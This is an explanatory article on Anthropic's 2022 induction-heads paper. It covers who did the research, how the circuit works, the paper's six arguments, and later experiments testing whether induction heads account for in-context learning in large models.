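# The Anthropic authors of "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022)

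## The paper, its 26 authors and who did what

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, is a paper about how language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, use the text they are given. All 26 authors worked at Anthropic, an AI company then little more than a year old. They published the paper on 8 March 2022 in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series on how such models work internally, and posted it to the preprint server arXiv that September.

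"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studies the induction head, a small circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word in a text and predicts that the word that came next will come next again. The authors hypothesized that such circuits, matching similar words as well as identical ones, may account for most of what large language models learn from their context. They had strong evidence for this in very small models and mostly indirect evidence in large ones, and they described their case as preliminary.

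### Tokens, attention heads and loss

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary (about 65,000 in Anthropic's models) a probability of coming next. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so that the tokens that actually came next get higher probabilities. Researchers measure the model's prediction error as its loss, so a lower loss is better. The loss on a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, measured in nats. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.69 nats, and a probability of one in ten gives about 2.3 nats.

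Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains them in plain terms. For each token in the text, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, and every layer reads from that list and adds its results to it. Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer contains several attention heads (twelve, in Anthropic's small models) that work in parallel. Each head gives weight to some of the earlier tokens and copies information from them to the current one. An MLP layer then processes each token's information separately. An earlier word can therefore affect the prediction of a later one only through attention heads, so they are the natural place to look for any mechanism that learns from context.

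Both papers belong to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a neural network. Elhage and colleagues compare it to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Their motive was safety. Developers keep discovering unplanned abilities in large models, sometimes years after training, and someone who understood the mechanisms might anticipate them.

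### Two meanings of in-context learning

In-context learning means that a model improves by using the text in its context, with no change to its weights. By 2022 researchers were measuring it in two different ways, and the paper's main claim depends on which measure the reader has in mind.

The better-known meaning comes from Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. In few-shot learning, they put worked examples of a task into the prompt, such as English words with their French translations, and asked the model to complete one more. They typically used between 10 and 100 examples. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of questions correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with as many as would fit. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples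 or recognizes one from its training.

The other meaning concerns how a model's loss changes over the course of a context, rather than how it performs tasks. A few months earlier, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had plotted loss at each position in a context of 1,024 tokens. It fell steadily with position, roughly as a power law. Similarly, the tenth paragraph of a letter is easier to guess than the first, because by then the reader knows the names, the subject and the style. Kaplan and colleagues also noticed that models learn short-range patterns earlier in training than longer-range ones.

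Olsson and colleagues chose the second meaning. They measure the gap between a model's average loss on the 50th token of a text and its average loss on the 500th. They acknowledge that the two positions are somewhat arbitrary, and report that other choices lead to the same conclusions. They preferred this more general approach because it captures everything a model gains from context, without depending on which tasks a researcher picks. However, a single average cannot isolate any particular behavior. Learning to expect a character's surname and working out the rules of a puzzle both show up as lower loss. So when they write that induction heads may explain the majority of in-context learning, they mean the majority of that drop in loss. They expected the drop to correlate with few-shot ability, which is a separate quantity, and they also looked at a few examples of few-shot learning.

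"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" shares eight authors with the GPT-3 paper and five with the scaling paper, which had ten authors.

### Where the work came from

The method goes back to Chris Olah's research on image-recognition networks at OpenAI. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues proposed that researchers study networks by examining individual neurons and the connections between them, as biologists came to study cells. They used two terms that also appear in the later papers. A feature is something meaningful that a network detects, such as a curve or a dog's head. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, they found neurons that respond to curves at particular angles and traced how the network builds these from detectors of lines and simpler curves. They also conjectured that similar features and circuits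 form in many different networks. If that is right, researchers can learn about other models by studying a circuit in one small model.

None of Olah's five co-authors on *Zoom In* is among the 26, though three of them appear in the 2022 paper's acknowledgments. The approach did not transfer easily to language models, because the vision networks had nothing like an attention head and the neurons in language models' MLP layers proved much harder to interpret than those in InceptionV1.

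Olah and the Anthropic team responded by studying simpler models. In the framework paper of December 2021, Elhage and colleagues examined transformers with no MLP layers and at most two attention layers. They found that a one-layer model amounts to a large set of lookup tables, which raise the probability of a particular next word based on the current word and one that appeared earlier. In a two-layer model, a head in the second layer can use the output of a head in the first, and it was in these models that they found and named induction heads. To check that the heads were following a general rule, they fed the model a repeating sequence of random tokens, where ordinary knowledge of language is useless, and the heads still located the right place to copy from. Olah later corrected a diagram in the paper because a software bug had hidden some of the interaction between heads. Two of the induction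 heads also drew on an additional first-layer head, so the circuit was a little more complicated than it had first seemed.

The 2021 paper has the same authors as the 2022 one, without Scott Johnston, and in it they promised a sequel on larger models. Nobody could yet work out an algorithm from the weights of a model with MLP layers, so the team used a different kind of evidence for the sequel. They watched models as they trained, changed their architecture and removed parts of them. Olsson and colleagues compare this to the way neuroscientists learn about a brain from its development and its injuries.

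### Who did the research

The paper closes with a detailed statement of contributions, and it shows that a handful of people did the interpretability research.

Catherine Olsson did most of the work, including many rounds of experiments that were left out of the final version. Olsson led the data collection and analysis throughout. The paper draws on snapshots of 34 models taken across their training, and on more than 50,000 ablations, in which the researchers removed a single attention head and measured what the model could no longer predict. Olsson also made the graphs in the large table comparing all the models, and wrote the first draft with Olah and Nelson Elhage.

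Olah mentored Olsson on the project, which began when Olah noticed a bump in the loss curve of a two-layer model, a short stretch early in training where the smooth decline is interrupted. Olah also had the idea of checking which tokens the model had become better or worse at predicting over the course of the bump, and made the connection to in-context learning. Olah found the example heads shown in the paper, including one that helps translate between languages.

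Elhage worked largely on making the experiments possible, writing Garcon, a tool for inspecting the internals of models of any size, and creating the attention-only models. Elhage also built and analyzed the "smeared-key" models, whose altered design makes it easier for induction heads to form, and set up the paper's interactive graphics.

Neel Nanda wrote the head evaluators with Olah and Olsson. These tests score each attention head on how strongly it behaves like an induction head, and much of the paper's evidence depends on them. Nanda also contributed to the text and edited it. The 2021 paper lists more contributions from Nanda, including analyzing the small models with Olah.

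The fifth name is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who suggested that the paper present its case as a series of separate arguments and worked on them with Olah, Olsson and Elhage. (*Zoom In* had defended its curve detectors in a similar way, with seven numbered arguments.) Amodei also collected the data for a set of models trained only on books, used to check that the results did not depend on one body of text.

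### Why the author list is so long

The order of the names carries some information, as do the symbols beside them.

| Place in the list | Mark | Names |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Core research contributor | Catherine Olsson, Nelson Elhage, Neel Nanda |
| 4–7 | Core infrastructure contributor | Nicholas Joseph, Nova DasSarma, Tom Henighan, Ben Mann |
| 8–20 | None | With a credit for training software: Zac Hatfield-Dodds, Danny Hernandez, Andy Jones, Kamal Ndousse. With no individual credit: Amanda Askell, Yuntao Bai, Anna Chen, Tom Conerly, Dawn Drain, Deep Ganguli, Scott Johnston, Jackson Kernion, Liane Lovitt |
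| 21–26 | None, except Olah (correspondence) | Dario Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Chris Olah |

The 2021 paper listed its three core researchers alphabetically. This one lists Olsson first, which fits the account of who did the work. The marks beside the names are a rougher guide, since Olah found both the circuit and the bump but has only the correspondence mark, not the one for core research.

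The four core infrastructure contributors were Joseph, Henighan, Mann and DasSarma. Joseph, Henighan and Mann were central to the software that trains large models across many processors at once, an effort led by Brown, McCandlish and Kaplan. Henighan and DasSarma managed the computing cluster, with advice from Brown and McCandlish, and DasSarma helped with unusual cluster jobs needed for interpretability work. Joseph also did a significant share of the editing. Ndousse, Jones, Hatfield-Dodds, Hernandez and Elhage also contributed to the training software.

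That leaves ten people whom the statement does not name: Askell, Bai, Chen, Conerly, Drain, Ganguli, Johnston, Kernion, Lovitt and Clark. Ganguli, Clark, Lovitt and Conerly were credited in 2021 with testing the explanations on themselves and giving feedback. The others were most likely included because, as the statement says, most of Anthropic's technical staff helped develop the training infrastructure. The study could not have happened without that infrastructure. The study's six "full-scale" models, which range from about 13 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), came from an earlier Anthropic project, which the company described in a paper with Askell as first author.

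It would be a mistake, then, to read the list as the roster of an interpretability team. It is closer to a staff list. When Anthropic announced a round of funding in April 2022, it put its whole workforce at around 40 people, against 26 names on the paper. (By May 2026 the company had about 3,000 employees, according to Palazzolo, in *Anthropic*, an organization chart for the news site The Information.)

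The last six names, in alphabetical order like the thirteen before them, are all founders of the company. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that Anthropic's filing to go public counts seven co-founders. inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude* lists these six and Daniela Amodei, who is thanked in the paper's acknowledgments. According to Palazzolo, all seven left OpenAI in 2020. Mann is a borderline case. Dina (2026) found in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that the filing leaves him out of the group of founders who control the company's votes, although Anthropic maintains that it is "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder."

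## How an induction head works, and the paper's six arguments

An induction head depends on a second attention head in an earlier layer. Both of Anthropic's papers demonstrate induction heads on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, which is useful because it repeats a few names many times. In these models, "Dursleys" is three tokens: "D", "urs" and "leys".

### The circuit, step by step

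The paragraph opens with "Mr and Mrs Dursley". A few sentences later "Mrs" appears again, and the model has to predict the next token.

1. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one just before it, and writes into each position which token it found there. The position of the first "D" now carries a mark for "Mrs".
2. At the second "Mrs", the induction head compares the current token with the marks at all earlier positions. The mark at "D" matches, so the head attends to "D". Olsson and colleagues call this prefix matching.
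3. The head then raises the probability of the token it is attending to, so "D" becomes a more likely next token. They call this copying.

The same steps then make "urs" more likely after "D", and so on, which is why induction heads are good at repeating whole passages. If there is no earlier match, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and otherwise does nothing.

Elhage and colleagues worked out the arithmetic behind this. At each position, a head computes three vectors (lists of numbers) called the query, the key and the value. The head multiplies the current position's query with an earlier position's key to calculate how much attention to give that position. It then adds up the earlier values, weighted by that attention. The first step, the query-key circuit, determines which positions the head attends to. The second, the output-value circuit, determines how the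 tokens there change the prediction. In an induction head, the key at "D" comes mainly from the mark that the previous-token head left, rather than from "D" itself. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the output of one head becomes part of another head's keys.

The simplest induction heads match a single token, but many match several, which helps in the Harry Potter text. Before "The Dursleys" appears for the second time, the singular "Dursley" has appeared three times and the plural once. A head that matched only "urs" would mostly find the wrong ending, while a head that also matched "The" could find the right one.

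Olsson and colleagues also saw signs that GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, builds the circuit in a different way. In this version, an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on that copy's position, and the induction head then attends to the next position. Anthropic's models could not do this because they store positions separately from the rest of the information about each token.

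Copying can make some predictions worse. The first two times "Mrs" appears in the passage, "Dursley" follows, but the third time the text reads "Mrs Potter". Once a model has formed induction heads, it gives too much probability to "D" at that point, and its loss on "Potter" is higher than before. Over the same period, it gets much better at predicting "leys" in "The Dursleys". The researchers present the passage only as an illustration, but most of the changes they saw were at repeated tokens, as one would expect if induction heads were responsible.

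Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by what it does, so that they can also identify induction heads in models with MLP layers. As in the 2021 paper, they test heads on repeated random tokens. They generate a sequence of 25 tokens, repeat it four times, and measure how much of a head's attention goes to the tokens that followed earlier copies of the current one. They measure copying in a separate test. A head that both attends in this way and copies counts as an induction head, regardless of the mechanism that produces the behavior.

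### Why one layer is not enough

The amount of attention between two positions depends only on what those two positions contain. Before the first attention layer runs, the position of "D" contains no information about the "Mrs" before it. All the heads in a layer run in parallel, so the previous-token head that an induction head relies on must be in an earlier layer.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved a version of this limit. They measure a transformer's size as the number of heads, times the length of the vectors, times the bits of precision. To do the task, a one-layer model's size must grow at least in proportion to the length of the text, while a two-layer model's need only grow with the logarithm of the length. Their proof uses a communication puzzle in which Alice holds a string of bits and Bob wants to know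 one of them, but Alice doesn't know which. If she can send only one message, it must contain as many bits as the string. But if a small one-layer transformer could do the induction task, Alice and Bob could fill alternate positions of a text, and Alice would only need to send a short summary of what the attention heads would read from her half. Since a message that short can't be enough, no such transformer exists.

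That result concerns growth, so it does not by itself rule out an induction head in a one-layer model of ordinary size. But none of Anthropic's standard one-layer models developed one. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are enough even for heads that match any fixed number of preceding tokens.

### The in-context learning score

Olsson and colleagues define the in-context learning score as a model's average loss on the 500th token minus its average loss on the 50th. They measured it for each snapshot of a model on 10,000 texts of 512 tokens. The score is negative because loss is lower at the later token, and a bigger gap means more learning from context.

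The gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens is less than 0.15 nats early in training, then rises to about 0.4 nats and stays there. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct token, so a difference in loss corresponds to a ratio of probabilities. After the rise, the model gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times (e^0.4) the probability it gives the correct 50th token, comparing geometric means. Before the rise, the ratio was below 1.16.

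### How strong the authors thought their evidence was

Of the paper's 34 models, twelve are small, with one to six layers, and half of these have no MLP layers. Six are full-scale models. The rest are small models trained only on books, and the smeared-key models with their controls. Olsson and colleagues graded their evidence for two claims, that induction heads are responsible for some in-context learning and that they are responsible for most of it. Each cell in the table shows the grade of the strongest argument.

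| Models | Induction heads contribute some | Induction heads contribute the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Small, without MLP layers | Strong (causal) | Strong (causal) |
| Small, with MLP layers | Strong (causal) | Medium (causal) |
| Large | Medium (correlational and mechanistic) | Medium (correlational) |

The bottom right cell is the paper's main hypothesis, and its "medium" rating comes from the first argument alone. For this hypothesis, the authors rated the second argument weak and the fourth and sixth as a matter of plausibility and analogy. They did not grade the third and fifth.

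### Argument 1: the phase change

The first argument is that induction heads and in-context learning appear together. In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning improves abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. For the small models, which trained on about 10 billion tokens in total, the paper's section on model details gives a range of about 1 to 3 billion. In the same window, a few attention heads that had scored low on prefix matching start to score high. Olsson and colleagues call this the phase change, by analogy with melting ice. More than 75% of a model's final in-context learning forms during it.

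The change is large enough to show up in the overall loss, which falls more steeply for a short time, creating the bump that Olah first noticed. The researchers also tracked each model's loss on the same 10,000 tokens throughout training and plotted the two main ways these losses varied. Each model's path on that plot turns sharply during the phase change. One-layer models show none of these effects.

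The team looked for an outside cause of the change. Small models trained only on books went through it too. The change did not appear to coincide with any scheduled adjustment to the training settings, although the learning rate was still increasing over the first 1.5 billion tokens, a period that overlaps with the change in the small models.

Still, two things can happen together without one causing the other. Olsson and colleagues list three reasons for caution:

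- They had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each large model, mostly taken at doubling intervals. The window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is itself a single doubling, so it contains about one snapshot.
- Something else may cause both changes. For example, this may be the point at which a model learns to pass information from one layer to the next, which would make induction heads possible along with many other mechanisms.
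- A constant score after the phase change does not mean that the mechanism stays constant. Predictions at the 50th token keep improving, so it probably takes more to keep the same distance ahead of them.

For the last reason, they consider their case more solid for the moment of the phase change than for the end of training.

Later work helps explain the timing. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) varied the context length and the number of texts a model processes per update. They could use these two settings to predict how many training tokens it takes for induction heads to form, with a correlation of 0.986. Model size made no significant difference. Anthropic's models all had contexts of 8,192 tokens and, at that stage, processed about a million tokens per update, so it is less surprising that small and large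 models changed at around the same time. This also means that the figure of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is specific to how Anthropic trained them.

### Argument 2: making induction heads easier to form

The second argument rests on an experiment. If induction heads need two layers only because the key at each position has to carry information about the token before it, then a model that gets this information for free should need only one. In the "smeared-key" models, each head therefore mixes the key at position j with the key at the position before:

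kⱼ ← σ(α)kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))kⱼ₋₁

Here α is a number that each head learns during training, and σ maps it to the range from 0 to 1. When σ(α) is 1, the head is an ordinary one. When it is close to 0, the key at "D" is essentially the key for "Mrs", and the head can do prefix matching without help from another head.

One-layer models with this modification went through the phase change, which ordinary one-layer models never do. Two-layer models went through it earlier than their controls, and the whole improvement shifted together. Olsson and colleagues reason that if induction heads were only one of several major causes, part of the improvement might have come early and the rest at the usual time.

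They conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large increase in in-context learning, and that larger models may well have other mechanisms. They present results only for models with one and two layers. The smeared-key test is also not perfectly targeted, since smeared keys would help with any pattern that depends on pairs of neighboring tokens. *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) develops a related design and includes a proof that, with this design, a single layer with a single head is enough for an induction head.

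### Argument 3: removing heads

Olsson and colleagues regard the ablations as by far their strongest evidence for the models the ablations cover. They ran a model once and recorded where every head attended. They then ran it again with one head's output set to zero, while forcing all the other heads to attend to the same places as before. They repeated this for each head at each snapshot to see how much of the in-context learning score depended on that head. Previous-token heads can look unimportant in this test because the induction heads keep the attention patterns that the previous-token heads helped to create.

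In small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all in-context learning from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Removing one of them also shifted the model's predictions back toward what they had been before the phase change. Oddly, removing most other heads increased the in-context learning score, which measures how much better the model predicts late tokens than early ones. The researchers explain that a model can predict some tokens from either general knowledge or context, so when its general knowledge is damaged, it relies more on context and the gap between early and late tokens grows.

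The results are harder to interpret in models with MLP layers. In an attention-only model, the heads' contributions more or less add up, so it makes sense to remove them one at a time. An MLP layer can combine the outputs of several heads, so removing one head might disrupt it even if that head had no real role in learning from context. If two heads do the same job, removing either may have little effect. In one small model with MLP layers, removing one induction head changed the score in the opposite direction from removing the others, and the authors don't explain why. They call these removal results "only suggestive" of induction heads being the main mechanism in such models.

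They did no ablations on the full-scale models because of the compute required. A larger model takes longer to run and has more heads to remove, so the compute needed grows as the number of parameters to the power of 1.33. A full set of ablations on the 13-billion-parameter model would therefore take about 10,000 times as much compute as on the 13-million-parameter one.

### Arguments 4 and 5: from copying to analogy

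Induction heads may explain copying in large models, but in-context learning includes much more than copying. The fourth argument is that some of these heads also do more than copy. In the 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found heads that pass their tests on random tokens and also handle more abstract patterns.

One of the induction heads helps with translation. The researchers gave the model the same sentence in English, then French, then German. As the model translates, the head attends to the word in the earlier versions whose meaning should come next, moving out of sequence where the word order differs. It scored 0.85 out of 1 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying. The authors guess that later layers have to process its output further.

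Another head detects a rule in text where each line contains a month or a color, then an animal or a fruit, then a number from 0 to 3 that depends on the two categories. "June lion" gets a 0, and "blue cherry" gets a 3. When the model is about to predict the number, the head puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines with the same two categories, compared with about 25% if its attention were spread evenly over the earlier lines. It often doesn't attend to lines that share a word but have a different combination of categories.

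In both cases, the head seems to look for something similar to the current token, rather than identical to it, and to promote something similar to what followed. This is close to few-shot learning, but the evidence is a handful of examples that the researchers picked out. They did not remove these heads to see whether the model could still do the tasks, so it is unclear how much the model relies on them.

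The fifth argument starts from the mechanism. An induction head uses earlier text as examples, and a longer text provides more of them, so its predictions should improve as the context grows. For small attention-only models, the researchers could check the mechanism in the weights without running the model. All the induction heads they examined in these models had a query-key circuit that favors matching tokens and an output-value circuit that makes the attended token more likely. They also saw no other plausible source for the improvement. The main alternative was a simpler copying head, but one-layer models have those too and improve much less.

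If earlier layers represent an English word and its French equivalent similarly, the same matching and copying could produce a translation. That would explain the heads in the 13-billion-parameter model, but Olsson and colleagues could not reverse-engineer those heads and offer this only as a hypothesis. The mechanism gives good reason to think that induction heads contribute something in models of every size, but very little indication of how much they contribute.

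### Argument 6: from small models to large ones

The last argument extrapolates from small models to large ones. Both go through the same phase change, and they differ little in how much in-context learning they do before it or after it. Their predictions shift in similar ways, and they all form induction heads. If the main mechanism were different in large models, Olsson and colleagues would expect some sign of it in these measurements, and they find none.

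In small attention-only models, induction heads form in the last layer, but in the two largest models most of them are in the first half of the network. Models with more than 16 layers also have a few heads that find the matching token and then make it less likely, and the authors could not explain why.

They also offer a rival explanation, which they consider the most compelling. Induction heads are one kind of head that builds on the output of earlier heads, and there may be many others. Large models have more heads, and so more room for these other kinds. If they all form during the phase change, the others could together account for more of the improvement than induction heads do above a certain model size. The measurements on large models cannot distinguish the two explanations, because both predict the same timing. Ablations could have helped.

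After the phase change, the in-context learning score is about 0.4 nats for every model with more than one layer, whether the model has two layers or 13 billion parameters. Large models predict better than small ones at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, perhaps because they have stored more information from training. After that, both improve by about the same amount. Olsson and colleagues point out that 0.4 nats is probably harder to gain from a better starting point, but they do not know why this difficulty should so closely offset the large models' greater ability.

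The puzzle matters for the paper's main claim because a mechanism could account for most of the score but little of why large models are good at learning tasks from examples. Brown and colleagues had found that performance on particular tasks, such as arithmetic, can change abruptly as models get larger. A score that is the same for a tiny model and a large one cannot reflect such differences.

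## How later experiments have tested the main claim

Later research has clearly shown that other models have induction heads, and has explained in detail how the heads form in a very simple model. Results on the paper's main claim, that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, depend heavily on how researchers measure in-context learning.

### Induction heads in other models

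Olsson and colleagues invited outside researchers to comment on their work and included two replications at the end of the paper. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reported that induction heads reliably formed in Redwood's own two-layer attention-only models. To test the simple description of the circuit, Redwood replaced a head's attention pattern with an idealized one and compared the effect on loss with that of removing the head. An idealized previous-token head recovered 99% of the difference. For the induction head, a rule of attending to exact matches and to the first token recovered about 65%. Letting the head match two tokens in a row recovered another 10%, leaving about a quarter unexplained.

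Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, applied the paper's behavioral test to GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, two families of publicly available models. Lieberum found likely induction heads mostly from the middle layers onward. In one GPT-2 head, almost every token in a repeated paragraph attended to the token that had followed it the first time. By the time of a February 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Neel Nanda had charted induction heads in 40 open-source models.

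In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) tested how much models rely on induction heads. They used sequences of random tokens in which simple copying fails. The sequences repeated several fixed chunks in random order, and the chunks were made from the same few tokens. A token might be followed by "a" in one chunk and by "b" in another, so predicting the next token requires identifying the current chunk. When the researchers removed all the induction heads from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy fell to chance. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse without them but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, made little difference.

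Some induction heads in the later layers had learned to attend to the right chunk, while those in earlier layers treated every match alike. The later heads seem to depend on other heads that supply information about the preceding tokens. When Saanum and colleagues removed one of these supporting heads from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the induction head after it still attended to tokens that had followed a match, but mostly in the wrong chunks. This fits Redwood's finding that real induction heads use more than one token of context. However, a model can predict a random sequence only by finding the repetition in it, so the experiment cannot show how much induction heads matter for other kinds of in-context learning.

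### How the heads form

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied the smallest task that requires the circuit. The model sees a list of items, each followed by a label, then sees one of the items again and has to give its label. Their model has two attention layers with one head each and no MLP layers. To make the mathematics tractable, they placed each layer's output beside the earlier information instead of adding it to that information.

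This model has 28D² weights, where D is the length of the vectors. Muşat and colleagues proved that training can change those weights in only 19 independent ways, however large D is. The proof assumes that all the weights start at zero, that each update uses the whole distribution of data, and that no direction in the data is special. In their experiments, only three of the 19 quantities ended up large. These correspond to the three steps of the circuit, which are attending to the previous token, prefix matching and copying. When the researchers held the other 16 at zero, the induction head formed slightly sooner. They also proved that the three always emerge in the same order, and that the total time this takes grows with the square of the context length.

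Aoyama and colleagues had also found that context length helps predict when induction heads form in models trained on ordinary text. But the quadratic rule comes from the minimal task and the modified model, and ordinary text gives a model many other things to learn. In 2022, Lieberum found that models easily learned induction from synthetic sequences only four tokens long, and argued that the context length they need probably depends on how useful induction is for the data.

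### Removing the heads from large models

Anthropic did no ablations on its full-scale models, so others ran the most direct test of the main claim. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) ablated heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B and measured few-shot accuracy instead of the 2022 paper's in-context learning score. They scored every head on prefix matching, then replaced the output of each head in the top 1% or 3% with its average over unrelated text. As a control, they did the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

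In their first set of tasks, the model has to label sequences "Foo" or "Bar" according to a pattern it can learn only from the examples. The table shows the percentage that Llama-3-8B labeled correctly after ten examples, where guessing would give 50%.

| Pattern | Intact model | Top 1% of induction heads removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% of induction heads removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
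| Letters that repeat (X H X H) | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Letters mirrored around a center (X B V B X) | 80.4 | 53.0 | 74.6 | 50.7 | 71.5 |
| Fruit and animal, or furniture and profession | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |

Removing about ten of Llama-3-8B's 1,024 attention heads was enough to reduce performance on the letter tasks to near chance. Performance on the word-pair task fell only when the researchers removed 3% of the heads.

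Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none on ordinary language tasks. When Llama-3-8B had to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, removing the 1% of heads with the highest induction scores cut this benefit by 63.8%, while removing random heads cut it by 11.8%. On a sentiment task, removing the high-scoring heads cut the benefit by 113%, so the model did worse with examples than without them. There were exceptions, including a hate-speech task on which removing these heads hurt Llama-3-8B no more than removing random ones.

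Crosbie and Shutova also tried leaving the induction heads in place and blocking only their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. On the pattern tasks, this usually reduced performance about as much as removing the heads, and in InternLM2-20B it often reduced it more. This is good evidence that the heads matter because of where they attend. They acknowledge that an experiment of this kind cannot show that induction heads are the only mechanism involved. It also cannot show that the heads account for most of the model's performance on a task, since a task may fail without a component that makes only a small contribution.

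### The case for function-vector heads

The main rival explanation involves function-vector heads. Research groups led by Eric Todd and Roee Hendel had found that certain attention heads carry a compact representation, called a function vector, of the task a prompt demonstrates. Adding this vector to a model's computation can make the model perform the task without useful examples.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To identify function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt so that its examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on correct prompts and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer.

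In seven of the models, the top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function-vector heads did not overlap. In the others, the overlap was between 5% and 15%. Still, the typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than about 90% to 95% of all heads, and in most models the typical induction head ranked similarly high by function-vector score. Removing heads by induction score alone can therefore damage the function-vector mechanism too.

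Yin and Steinhardt dealt with this by removing induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads, and then the other way around. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads in this way did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads did much more, and the gap widened as models got larger. In the smallest model, the two types mattered about equally. (Nanda is among the people they thank for feedback.)

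They also measured the original in-context learning score and found nearly the opposite. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the score more than removing function-vector heads did. This supports the original paper by its own measure. But the difference shrank in larger models, so extrapolating even this result to models much bigger than 7 billion parameters is risky.

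Yin and Steinhardt then tracked how heads in seven of the models developed during training. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started as induction heads, but no function-vector head became an induction head. They suggest that learning induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism, though they note that some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. If they are right, induction heads could be important while a model is learning to use examples but matter much less once training is over.

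Function-vector heads may not all work the same way. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides them into "writers" and "cancellers", so removing all of them at once may hide effects that partly offset each other.

### Copying tokens and copying meanings

Olsson and colleagues expected the heads that copy tokens in large models to handle looser matches as well, such as a word and its translation. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and found that mostly different heads do the two jobs. Token induction heads copy the next token, while what they call concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word. If a model splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing", a token head attends to the next piece, and a concept head attends to the end of the word, where information about its meaning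 tends to be.

To separate concept heads from token heads, Feucht and colleagues gave the models a list of ten words followed by a second list, such as translations or synonyms of the first. In Llama-2-7B, removing concept heads damaged translation but not the copying of nonsense. Removing token heads stopped the model from copying nonsense, but it could still translate. When asked to copy a sentence after 32 token heads were removed, the model often paraphrased it instead. The results were similar in two of the other models and less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

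These findings support part of the original hypothesis, since large models do appear to have a looser form of induction that finds a related word and copies its meaning. But most of the heads that score highest on copying random tokens don't do this, which counts against another part of the hypothesis because Olsson and colleagues used random tokens to identify induction heads.

### Training a model not to copy

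All these ablations were done on fully trained models, so they cannot show whether a model has to develop induction heads before it can learn anything else from context. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, changed the training instead. They trained two models with a billion parameters on the same 41.7 billion tokens. For one, they excluded from the loss every token that an induction head could have predicted, meaning any token that completes a pair already seen in the context. These made up 31.7% of all tokens, which helps explain why models learn induction so early.

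By step 5,000, the ordinary model could continue a repeated random sequence with 93.7% accuracy, against 13.3% for the model without the incentive to copy. A third model, for which the researchers left out the same number of tokens at random, reached 93.5%. The model without the incentive to copy never went through the usual phase change, and only one of its 128 heads ever scored above 80% on prefix matching, compared with 12 in the ordinary model.

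Şahin and colleagues then tested both models on 34 few-shot tasks that require an answer from outside the prompt, such as naming a country's capital. The ordinary model averaged 20.6% and the other 19.5%. In some cases, a model could copy the right answer because it appeared among the examples. Without those cases, the ordinary model averaged 15.1% and the other 22.1%. The two improved at similar points in training, so the phase change does not seem to be a precondition for this kind of learning.

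In the same experiment, the in-context learning score jumped in the ordinary model, as Olsson and colleagues had found, but got worse in the other model. When the researchers counted only texts in which neither the 50th nor the 500th token could be copied, the jump disappeared and the models no longer differed significantly. So the score mostly measures copying, which makes it less surprising that copying heads account for most of it.

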